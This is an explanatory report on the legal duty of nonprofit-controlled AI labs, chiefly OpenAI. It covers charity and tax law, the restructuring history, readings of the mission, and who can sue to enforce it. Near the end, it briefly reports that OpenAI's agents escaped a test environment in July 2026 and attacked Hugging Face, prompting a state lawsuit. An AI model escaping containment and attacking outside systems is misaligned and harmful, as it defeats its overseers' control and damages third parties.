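# The public-interest duty of nonprofit AI labs and how it can be enforced

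## How a charity comes to control a commercial AI lab

Shareholders own most of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, also has shareholders, but a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time, according to *Our structure* on OpenAI's website. The Foundation's founding document gives it a charitable purpose, which is a public aim that the law requires its assets and activities to serve. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and it defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

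The Foundation therefore has a legal duty to serve the public, while the business it controls competes for customers, engineers and investment. OpenAI's founders started a research charity without planning this combination, but the charity ran short of money.

### What a charity is in law

A nonprofit corporation is a legal person like any other corporation, so it can own property, sign contracts, hire people and go to court. A board of directors runs it, but it has no shareholders and therefore no owners. It may charge for what it does and end the year with a surplus. If it is a charity, it may not pay that surplus to its founders, directors or donors. It has to use the money for its purpose, and if it closes, whatever remains goes to another charity or to public use.

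Charitable status brings tax benefits and trust. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, exempts charities from income tax on their charitable work, and donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Donors also have less reason to fear that somebody will profit personally from the results. OpenAI (2015) appealed to this trust in its founding announcement, saying that research "free from financial obligations" could focus better on human impact and promising to share any patents with the world.

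To keep its tax exemption, a charity must ensure that its main activities advance its mission, and it may not operate for private benefit, which means gain to insiders or investors beyond what is incidental to its purpose. When OpenAI applied for the exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no "role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to an Associated Press report carried by TRT World. It has since done both. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw no problem in that, because plans may develop after an application and OpenAI had reported the changes on its annual tax returns. Other nonprofit lawyers wondered whether OpenAI had reached the limits of how charities and businesses may mix.

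A charity has no shareholders to watch its directors, so it relies heavily on their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In an ordinary company, directors owe that loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A charity's directors owe it to the organisation and its purpose, so they may have to turn down a deal that would make investors, staff or themselves richer.

A charitable trust is property that someone holds for a public purpose instead of for named people. OpenAI's charity is a corporation, not strictly a trust, but courts apply some trust rules to nonprofit corporations, and regulators use the language of trusts too. California's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf. In December 2024, a deputy to the attorney general wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose",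 according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company*.

The letter asked how OpenAI meant to move assets out of the nonprofit. Critics had complained that a startup could collect a charity's tax advantages while it was small, then drop its charitable status once it had something to sell. One of these critics was Meta, a direct competitor with its own reasons to slow OpenAI down, but the merits of the complaint don't depend on Meta's motives.

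### How a charity can own a business

A charity can own shares in a company, or the whole company. The company is a separate legal person, which pays tax on its profits as its rivals do and can take outside investors as co-owners. Whatever it pays out on the charity's shares goes to the charity's purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that observers often draw a comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the pharmaceutical companies behind some well-known diabetes and weight-loss drugs and spends its share of the proceeds on research and health. Such arrangements are more common in Europe than in the United States.

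A charity can control a company without owning most of it. Whoever appoints a company's directors controls it, and a company may attach that power to a special class of shares, however small their claim on the profits. When OpenAI finished its latest restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity, held 26% of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation nevertheless kept the sole power to appoint directors through what the company calls Class N shares, as described by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring.

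The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The directors may put the public benefit first even if that reduces sales or profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. But The News International pointed out that PBC status does not guarantee that a company will put its mission above profit, because the law requires only a balance. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors don't have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests.

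### Why frontier AI strains the form

Frontier AI means the most capable current models. To train one, a lab processes enormous quantities of data on thousands of specialised chips, and it needs even more chips to run the model for users. Most of the trouble for nonprofit labs starts with the cost of this processing power, which the industry calls compute.

OpenAI's funding looked ample at first. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) introduced it as a billion-dollar nonprofit because its backers had committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. But OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, plus credits and discounts from cloud companies. By 2019, it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash donated.

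Both figures come from a post in which OpenAI argued for a looser structure, so it had a motive to make the gap look wide. Still, its later fundraising suggests that the 2019 estimate was much too low. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in committed capital from a single funding round, roughly 890 times the total of those cash donations, at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it closed about the first $11 billion of another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

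Donations can pay for AI research, and they paid for OpenAI's early work, which ranged from game-playing programs to robotics. But they can't plausibly pay for a lab that trains frontier models and serves hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI interpreted its purpose as requiring such a lab. Sam Altman, its chief executive, defended that interpretation in a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, writing that making its services broadly available to humanity takes hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually take trillions. Someone who thought the purpose called mainly for careful research would arrive at a much smaller sum.

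A lab that wants sums like these has to raise them from investors, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners, entitled to a share of the profits up to a cap, while the nonprofit kept control as general partner. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The round raised over $100 million, so its investors could together collect more than $10 billion before they all reached the cap. OpenAI's founders more or less had in mind that it would become one of the most profitable companies in history, and the nonprofit's claim to the excess would be worth a great deal only if it did.

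OpenAI's investor paperwork opened with large purple boxes stating the terms plainly. Everyone who signed accepted that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

That structure held for about five years. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was reporting that, at the scale of capital it now needed, investors wanted conventional shares and fewer special arrangements. It also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. The directors owed their fiduciary duty to the mission, so investors had to hope that pursuing it would also bring them a return. Altman's letter of May 2025 gave a further reason to drop the cap, arguing that it had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate but not now that there were many. The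 restructuring that October replaced the capped shares with ordinary stock, so the charity now gains in proportion to its holding instead of collecting everything above a cap. The charity also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. OpenAI says this will bring it significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Investors can also attach conditions that affect how a lab is run. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A charity's board would want to decide when to go public with the charity's purpose in mind, but $35 billion of investment may depend on that decision.

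A charity may well also lose engineers to companies that offer equity (ownership shares), because it can pay good salaries but has no equity to give. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for creating the 2019 subsidiary. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, has since revealed in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). That is over 200 times the cash that donors gave to the whole organisation. The people who know most about whether a product serves the charitable purpose therefore also stand to gain from selling it. OpenAI recognised this conflict of interest in 2019 and allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

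The charity's own activity shrank as the business grew. Most of the staff moved to the new subsidiary, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions, while the business closed a $6.6 billion funding round. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, cautioned that tax forms are a poor measure of OpenAI's charitable work, because it matters equally whether the product itself serves humanity as its makers envisioned. On that view, a charity with hardly any budget could still be fulfilling its purpose through its company, provided it really controls that company.

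### OpenAI's history in dates

- December 2015: Altman, Elon Musk, Brockman and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit research company.
- March 2019: OpenAI sets up its capped-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board fires Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
- December 2024: OpenAI publishes a plan for a PBC to run and control the business, leaving the nonprofit to charitable projects.
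- May 2025: OpenAI reverses course and announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring into the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, as announced by its chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*.
- May 2026: After a three-week trial, a federal court in California dismisses Musk's claims against OpenAI because he sued too late.
- November 2026: California sues OpenAI, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

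### The legal forms of AI labs

A lab can be purely a charity, as OpenAI was from 2015 until 2019, or a business controlled by a charity, as OpenAI is today. It can also be a public benefit corporation (PBC) that no charity controls, like Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Or it can be part of an ordinary company with no special public duty, as Musk's lab xAI is now, after merging with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (Lyn, 2026, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims*).

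## What the public-interest obligation requires

An AI lab that is a charity, or that a charity controls, owes its public duty to a written purpose. OpenAI has published many written versions of its purpose since 2015, in different words for different readers. Anyone who wants to hold it to that purpose must first decide which version counts.

### Which document binds

The main documents, from the strongest in law to the weakest, are:

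1. The certificate of incorporation, which founders file with a state to create the corporation. (Many states call it the articles of incorporation.) It fixes the purpose, and the directors have no power to act outside it.
2. The application for tax exemption, in which a new charity tells the IRS what it plans to do. Plans may change, but a charity that materially changes its work may no longer be able to rely on the approval it got.
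3. A charter or similar statement of principles. The board that adopts one can usually drop it, unless a contract gives it more force.
4. The mission statement on the annual tax return. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, so the statement should be accurate, but it doesn't alter the purpose.
5. Promises in blog posts, interviews and testimony. Few of these bind anyone by themselves, although a donor may have given money because of one, and consumer law forbids businesses to mislead the public.

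The weaker documents still matter because courts may use them to interpret the certificate. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, explained that courts in both states interpret a nonprofit's purpose much as they interpret a contract. A Delaware court keeps to the plain meaning unless the words are ambiguous. A California court considers outside evidence more readily, as long as the words could reasonably have the meaning the evidence supports. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and "benefits all of humanity" has no obvious plain meaning, so old applications and blog posts could matter a good deal in court.

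### OpenAI's wording since 2015

OpenAI filed its original certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015 and later attached a copy to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's registry of charities. The certificate stated that the corporation's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also stated that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The purpose clause did not mention AGI, humanity or safety.

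The certificate's terms on money were much stricter. The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, a phrase California repeated in its 2024 letter.

In April 2020, a year after creating its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This replaced a purpose about funding research with one about how a future technology turns out. Yet the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI as having been incorporated in 2015 with the AGI mission, and OpenAI told a federal court in April 2025 that it had kept the same mission since its founding. The wording of the 2015 certificate doesn't support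 either claim. OpenAI can reply that its founding announcement already mentioned benefiting "humanity as a whole", so the amendment only made the original idea explicit.

The directors were bound by the corporation's purpose, but they could make this change to it largely by themselves. Under the 2016 bylaws, they were also the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate.

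Some courts limit what such an amendment achieves. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a charity to change its purposes but held that money it had accepted under the old purposes still had to be used for them. Courts in Delaware and California don't have to follow that decision, but if they did, gifts that OpenAI received before April 2020 would still have to be used for AI research and, "when applicable", for open-sourcing the results.

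OpenAI's 2016 application to the IRS was more specific about openness. OpenAI disclaimed any role in commercial products and wrote that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also called regular sharing of its research "central to the mission", as quoted in The Columbian. In its 2017 registration with California, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

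OpenAI closely followed the wording of the tax regulations in its IRS application to show that it met their criteria. Under those regulations, scientific research excludes work that businesses ordinarily do as part of their commercial operations, and it counts as being in the public interest if its results are available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis. Research can also qualify on other grounds, such as aiming to cure a disease, so a charity that stops publishing doesn't automatically stop qualifying. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the change of course by arguing that the best way to accomplish the mission is to develop products, many of them free, that help people solve problems.

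The 2018 OpenAI Charter states the AGI mission in its familiar form and adds that OpenAI will "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Its "stop-and-assist" clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

The Charter alone would be a policy that the board could withdraw, but OpenAI has written it into contracts. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers one of the companies in its investment structure, gives the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The agreement uses another version of the mission, to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity".

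### The missing word "safely"

The rewording that drew the most attention was OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission on its tax return for 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change. OpenAI had previously said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission on the new return, OpenAI (2025), is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring.

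OpenAI once mentioned both safety and freedom from financial pressure in the mission box of its tax return, but it now mentions neither. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 refers to helping the world build "safe AI technology", so Fortune (2026) was not quite right to report that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the box has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

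None of this changed the legal purpose in OpenAI's certificate. The new return uses the phrase that OpenAI put in its certificate in April 2020, so OpenAI could fairly say that it had only made the form match. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also leaves the mission as the certificate states it, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The word missing from the tax form is therefore rather weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities.

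### The legal tests for a charity

Courts look to a charity's purpose clause to determine what the charity is for. Federal tax law adds tests that every charity must meet. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code requires an organisation to be "organized and operated exclusively" for charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes.

To be "organized" for exempt purposes, an organisation must have a founding document that limits it to those purposes and dedicates its assets to them, even after it closes. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation does both.

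"Operated" refers to what the charity does. The word "exclusively" would rule out most charities if courts took it literally, so the regulations treat it as "primarily" and allow an insubstantial amount of other activity. But in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose destroys the exemption, however many exempt purposes the charity also has. A charity may still sell things if the sales advance its purpose. Whether OpenAI satisfies the test therefore depends partly on whether it sells chatbot subscriptions to benefit humanity or as an end in itself.

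The obligation also depends on how the charity holds the business. Tax authorities generally attribute a partnership's activities to its partners, but don't attribute a genuinely separate corporation's activities to its shareholders. When OpenAI's business became a for-profit in 2019, it was a partnership, so its conduct was directly relevant to the nonprofit's tax exemption.

The closest precedent is a 1998 IRS ruling on hospitals that charities ran jointly with businesses. The IRS accepted an arrangement in which the charity chose most of the board and the governing documents put the community's health ahead of profit. It rejected another in which the charity chose only half of the board and the documents set no such priority. OpenAI's 2019 structure, with a controlling nonprofit and written warnings to investors that the Charter came first, looks a lot like the arrangement the IRS accepted.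 The business became a corporation in October 2025, so the Foundation is probably less exposed on this point.

A charity must also avoid giving more than incidental private benefit. To be incidental, a private benefit must be an unavoidable by-product of the public benefit and small in comparison with it. For example, the IRS approved an organisation that cleaned a public lake, even though lakeside property owners also gained, because nobody could have cleaned the lake without benefiting them.

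In 1989 the Tax Court refused a tax exemption to a school for political campaign workers because nearly all of its graduates went to work for Republicans. The school did educate people, and no insider had taken its money, but it benefited the party's candidates too much. The rule is stricter for insiders such as directors and founders, who may take nothing beyond reasonable pay. Breaking these rules can lead to penalty taxes or loss of the exemption.

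OpenAI can argue that its investors' returns are unavoidable, since donations would never have paid for frontier models. It is almost impossible to tell whether those returns are also small compared with the public's gain, because nobody has a credible figure for that gain. A charity may pay a market price for capital, just as it may pay interest to a bank. The arrangement becomes suspicious if investors get better terms than the charity needed to offer, or if the charity starts to choose its work for their sake.

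State law also requires the directors themselves to keep to the nonprofit's purpose. Delaware's leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute about a family foundation. The state's Supreme Court held that those who control such a foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". In the court's view, any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers). The directors therefore can't authorise it, even unanimously.

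#### The English test

English law sets stricter requirements when a charity is formed. Under the Charities Act 2011, a charity's purpose must fall within a statutory list, which includes advancing education, health and science, and must also be for the public benefit. The benefit must be identifiable and cannot be presumed. It must reach the public or a sufficient section of it, and any harm must not outweigh it. In 1947 the House of Lords refused charitable status to a society that campaigned against animal experiments, partly because it judged that harm to medical research would outweigh any moral gain.

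A frontier lab seeking charitable status in England could have to show that the dangers of its technology don't outweigh the benefits. An American charity must not break the law or offend fundamental public policy, but it faces no similar general test that weighs good against harm.

English courts are also strict about vague purposes. In a 1944 case a bequest for "charitable or benevolent" objects failed because a benevolent object need not be charitable. By that logic a bare purpose of benefiting humanity might well fail, unless the rest of the document confined it to charity, as OpenAI's 2015 certificate did. In the United States a vague purpose can pass registration and cause difficulty only years later, when somebody tries to enforce it.

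### When a nonprofit corporation holds its assets on trust

How much freedom a charity's directors have depends on whether trust law or corporate law applies. Trustees must follow terms set by someone else, usually need a court's permission to depart from those terms, and generally may not deal with the trust for their own profit, even at a fair price.

A corporation owns its property outright. Its directors can change strategy, and they may approve a deal in which one of them has an interest if they follow certain rules. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, such a deal could stand if the board knew the facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if it was fair to the corporation.

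Courts apply trust rules to a nonprofit corporation in two main situations. The first is when a donor gives money for a particular use and the charity accepts it on those terms. If someone gives a hospital money for a cancer ward, the hospital can't spend it on a car park. OpenAI's bylaws allow for this by making the board's discretion over grants "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds". But they also give OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over the contributions it receives, unless the board decides otherwise in a particular case. That would help OpenAI argue that most of its gifts were unrestricted. A donor who claims otherwise needs evidence of the terms, such as a gift agreement or related letters.

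In the other situation, the court finds the trust in the corporation's own founding document. California's courts have gone furthest here, holding that a corporation organised solely for charity holds its assets in trust for its declared purposes.

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charitable corporation in Los Angeles leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the corporation had been set up to run a hospital and could not abandon that purpose for clinics, even though the clinics were clearly charitable and the articles were broad enough to allow them.

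Delaware's courts tend to apply corporate law. In *Oberly* the court judged the directors by corporate standards but insisted that they had a special duty to the charity's goals. Both approaches could apply to OpenAI. In the 2025 agreement, the California Attorney General claims responsibility for enforcing trusts and founding documents, including those of out-of-state charities, and OpenAI agrees that it holds "charitable assets in California". The agreement also describes the directors' duties as duties under Delaware law.

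If a judge finds that the property is held in trust, the dispute is mostly about whether it went to the right use, and a director's honest belief that another use was better is little defence. Honest belief matters a great deal under corporate law, where the dispute is mostly about whether the directors acted loyally and carefully.

### Three readings of "benefits all of humanity"

None of these tests settles what OpenAI's purpose means. A court could not take the wording literally, because hardly any technology leaves everyone better off and no lab can "ensure" anything about the whole world. It could read the purpose less strictly in at least three ways, each with some support in what OpenAI has written or its leaders have said.

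- As a rule about assets, the purpose requires OpenAI to use everything the charity owns for the public and let nobody take it for private gain. This is closest to the 2015 certificate.
- Understood as a rule about safe conduct, it requires OpenAI to develop and release AI without endangering people. Delaware's attorney general takes it to include this, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit's mission was "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial".
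- If it is about who shares the gains, OpenAI must spread the benefits widely. In 2017 OpenAI told California that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

#### Selling equity to pay for computing

On the assets reading, a charity may sell shares if the price is fair and the money goes into the mission, because it has swapped one asset for another. It would breach its duty if it sold at a low price or quietly handed over control through the sale. A petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website makes a broader complaint of this type, accusing OpenAI of failing to reserve its charitable assets for their designated purpose.

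Safe conduct depends on which of a lab's decisions investors can influence. If their money depends on a product milestone or a stock-market listing, the board has a reason to hurry. But OpenAI argues in its Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, and staying there is expensive.

An equity sale is hardest to defend if the charity's purpose is to share the gains, because every share sold moves part of the future profit from the charity to private owners. Altman said in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded it might capture an almost unlimited amount of value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The profit cap addressed that concern, at least on paper, until the 2025 restructuring removed it. OpenAI can reply that a smaller share of a well-funded lab may bring the public more than full ownership of one that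 has fallen behind. That is plausible, but it depends on a forecast that a court could not easily check.

#### Releasing a model before testing is complete

On the assets reading, a reckless release matters mainly because it could bring lawsuits and fines that drain the charity's wealth. Releasing a model too early is the most natural breach of a duty of safe conduct. But testing is never fully complete, so a critic would have to show that OpenAI skipped tests it had considered necessary or ignored bad results. The 2025 letter Not for Private Gain cited press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety testing to meet a release schedule. If internal records confirmed those reports, they would support a much stronger case than a general complaint that a model was dangerous.

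If the purpose is to share the gains, though, it may favour an early release, because people get a useful tool sooner. OpenAI also presents broad access as a form of safety. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared it to how societies made cars safer with better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. Since October 2025, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Revenue therefore can't justify an early release, but directors can still invoke the mission for or against one, because it arguably includes both access and caution.

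#### Withholding research once promised to the public

Unpublished research is an asset, and secrecy may raise its value. Under the assets reading, OpenAI can keep research secret if the extra value serves its purpose. The question is harder for gifts made under the 2015 certificate, but even there OpenAI promised only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

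Safe conduct may require secrecy, since a published model can't be recalled and anyone can download it, including criminals. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a duty to share the gains, because freely published research reaches competitors, universities and poor countries. A free chatbot also reaches many people, but it lets them use the technology without giving them the knowledge behind it.

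Whether OpenAI acted within its purpose in withholding a particular piece of work depends largely on why it did so. Safety is a reason within that purpose, but keeping a lead over rivals is one only if the lead serves humanity. Selling access to a model while keeping its workings secret doesn't prove a commercial motive, because a lab can monitor paying customers in ways it can't monitor someone who has downloaded a copy.

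### Breaching a purpose this broad

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the organisation. In *Oberly*, the court was no more willing to question the wisdom of a charity's reasonable decisions than of an ordinary company's. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws also protect directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports or outside experts.

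That, combined with the phrase "benefits all of humanity", may leave almost nothing to enforce. The directors can defend either release or delay, and either publication or secrecy. Under the Charter, they can even defend giving up their own attempt to build AGI if they help someone else build it well. They can justify any profitable decision by arguing that it keeps the lab at the frontier and that the mission requires being there. In its submission to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described the nonprofit form as a way "to marshal private resources bound by strong commitments to the public good". If those commitments need the resources to be effective, directors who raise more will nearly always appear loyal to the purpose.

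According to *Not for Private Gain*, the claim that OpenAI must stay ahead assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do, so it needs evidence about both OpenAI's conduct and theirs. *Not for Private Gain* accepts that the board may consider investors' interests when doing so advances the nonprofit's purpose, and objects only when the board does so at the purpose's expense. This distinction seems right in principle, but a violation is difficult to prove in court because a well-advised board will record the mission as its reason either way.

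Still, the purpose is about AGI, which makes it much narrower than doing good in general. Under the abandoned plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would have traded control for shares and funded health care, education and science. *Not for Private Gain* compared this to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The analogy is a bit dramatic, but the legal point resembles *Queen of Angels*, where spending on another worthy cause didn't excuse the charity from serving the one it was set up for. A court could reach the same conclusion about OpenAI without deciding what would benefit humanity most.

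Courts also defer less when directors stand to gain from a decision, and may then examine whether the deal was fair. They do not defer to directors who acted in bad faith. In a 2006 case about the Walt Disney Company, Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors act in bad faith when, for example, they intentionally act for a purpose other than advancing the corporation's best interests. For a charity, advancing those interests means pursuing its charitable purpose. So if directors admitted in an email that they were releasing a model to please investors and that they thought it unsafe, the email could prove a breach even if the charity's purpose were very broad.

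Directors can also breach their duty by failing to monitor the organization. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI does have a Safety and Security Committee, so a claim against its directors would have to focus on whether warnings reached the committee and how it responded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

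California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over that attack in November 2026. He blamed a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which comes close to accusing it of abandoning its purpose. But *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, even though the Foundation is itself a defendant. To win, the state has to prove things like misleading statements, unauthorised access to other people's systems and harm to the community, but not what the directors believed about the good of humanity.

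## Who has the legal right to enforce it

Bonta could have brought his two claims against any business in California, whether or not a charity controlled it. Any state can sue a company that harms its residents, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT. But enforcing a charitable purpose requires standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, and very few people or agencies have it.

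### The enforcement gap

If the directors of an ordinary company break their duties, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). They have a financial incentive to do so, because any money the company recovers makes their shares more valuable. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors can watch one another, but *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by ten people who work in charity regulation, points out that they have no financial incentive to do it rigorously. The paper adds that donors often can't check how a charity spent their money.

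The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue either. If a trust pays for the education of someone's grandchildren, each grandchild can take the trustee to court. But a charity serves the public, and courts don't want to hear a separate case from everyone who might benefit. OpenAI is an extreme example, since its beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025).

American law leaves enforcement of a nonprofit lab's public-interest duty mostly to attorneys general, who sue on the public's behalf. Large shareholders in OpenAI Group may also be able to sue over how the company balances profit with public benefit, but that duty belongs to the company, not the charity.

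### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

An attorney general doesn't have to show any personal loss to sue. In Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Attorney General Charles Oberly brought *Oberly v. Kirby* in that role. To win such a case, the state has to prove that the directors breached their fiduciary duty or acted outside the charity's purpose.

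California's attorney general gets his powers over charities mainly from Government Code section 12580 and the sections after it. These sections also cover charities from other states that do business or hold charitable property in California. Section 12598 gives him "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of public benefit corporations. (In California's charity law, that term means a kind of nonprofit, not a for-profit PBC like OpenAI Group.) Section 12588, which the consumer group Public Citizen has pointed to, lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its articles. He can therefore demand documents before he decides whether to sue, which an ordinary plaintiff generally can't do.

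At first, OpenAI's critics had to argue that California had jurisdiction. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) noted that OpenAI had built up its assets in California, did most of its work there and had little contact with Delaware. The 2025 agreement largely settled the question, but it puts the directors' duties under Delaware law. Delaware therefore probably has a stronger case when it challenges a director's conduct, and California when it challenges the use of assets.

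California's attorney general also has longer to sue than most plaintiffs, generally ten years under these statutes. He might therefore be able to bring a claim about OpenAI's March 2019 restructuring until March 2029.

### Directors and officers

Until 1980, California's statutes gave only the attorney general the right to sue over a breach of charitable trust. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the charity itself may now sue, and so may:

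- its directors and officers;
- its members, if it has any, suing in its name;
- anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back;
- relators, who are private parties with the attorney general's permission to sue.

Section 5233 gives directors and officers a similar right to sue over self-dealing (deals in which a director has a personal financial interest). Under section 5223, a director can ask a court to remove another director for fraud or gross abuse of authority.

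The obvious way for a board to defeat such a lawsuit is to get rid of the director who brought it, as happened to Debra Turner of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego. Prebys had cut his son out of his trust and left the foundation whatever remained after other gifts. The son threatened to contest this. The other four directors supported a settlement, which cost $15 million including taxes. Turner opposed it and sued them in May 2017. At that November's board election, the four nominated one another, nobody nominated Turner, and she lost her seat. Two lower courts then held that she had also lost her right to continue the case.

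California's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero wrote that a director who sues needs to hold office only when the lawsuit begins. Otherwise, directors accused of wrongdoing could end the case by voting out their accuser, and few directors would dare to sue.

The ruling does not cover directors who resign before they sue, so the members who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 would have had to file while still on the board. California wrote section 5142 for nonprofits formed under its own law, and a court might not apply it to a Delaware corporation such as OpenAI.

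Delaware law is less favorable to directors who sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a company director bring a derivative suit, partly because shareholders could bring one instead. That reasoning applies poorly to a charity, which has no shareholders. OpenAI's directors might also avoid the restriction by suing as members, since the 2016 bylaws made them the corporation's only members.

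### Donors and people with a special interest

Most donors lose any right to sue once they have made their gift. Atkins and colleagues report that the attorney general often has sole authority to enforce a gift while the donor is alive, and nearly always does after the donor's death. In a 1997 case, a foundation complained that the University of Bridgeport had misused the foundation's gift for medical scholarships after closing its nursing school. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation couldn't sue, because it had not reserved a right to do so.

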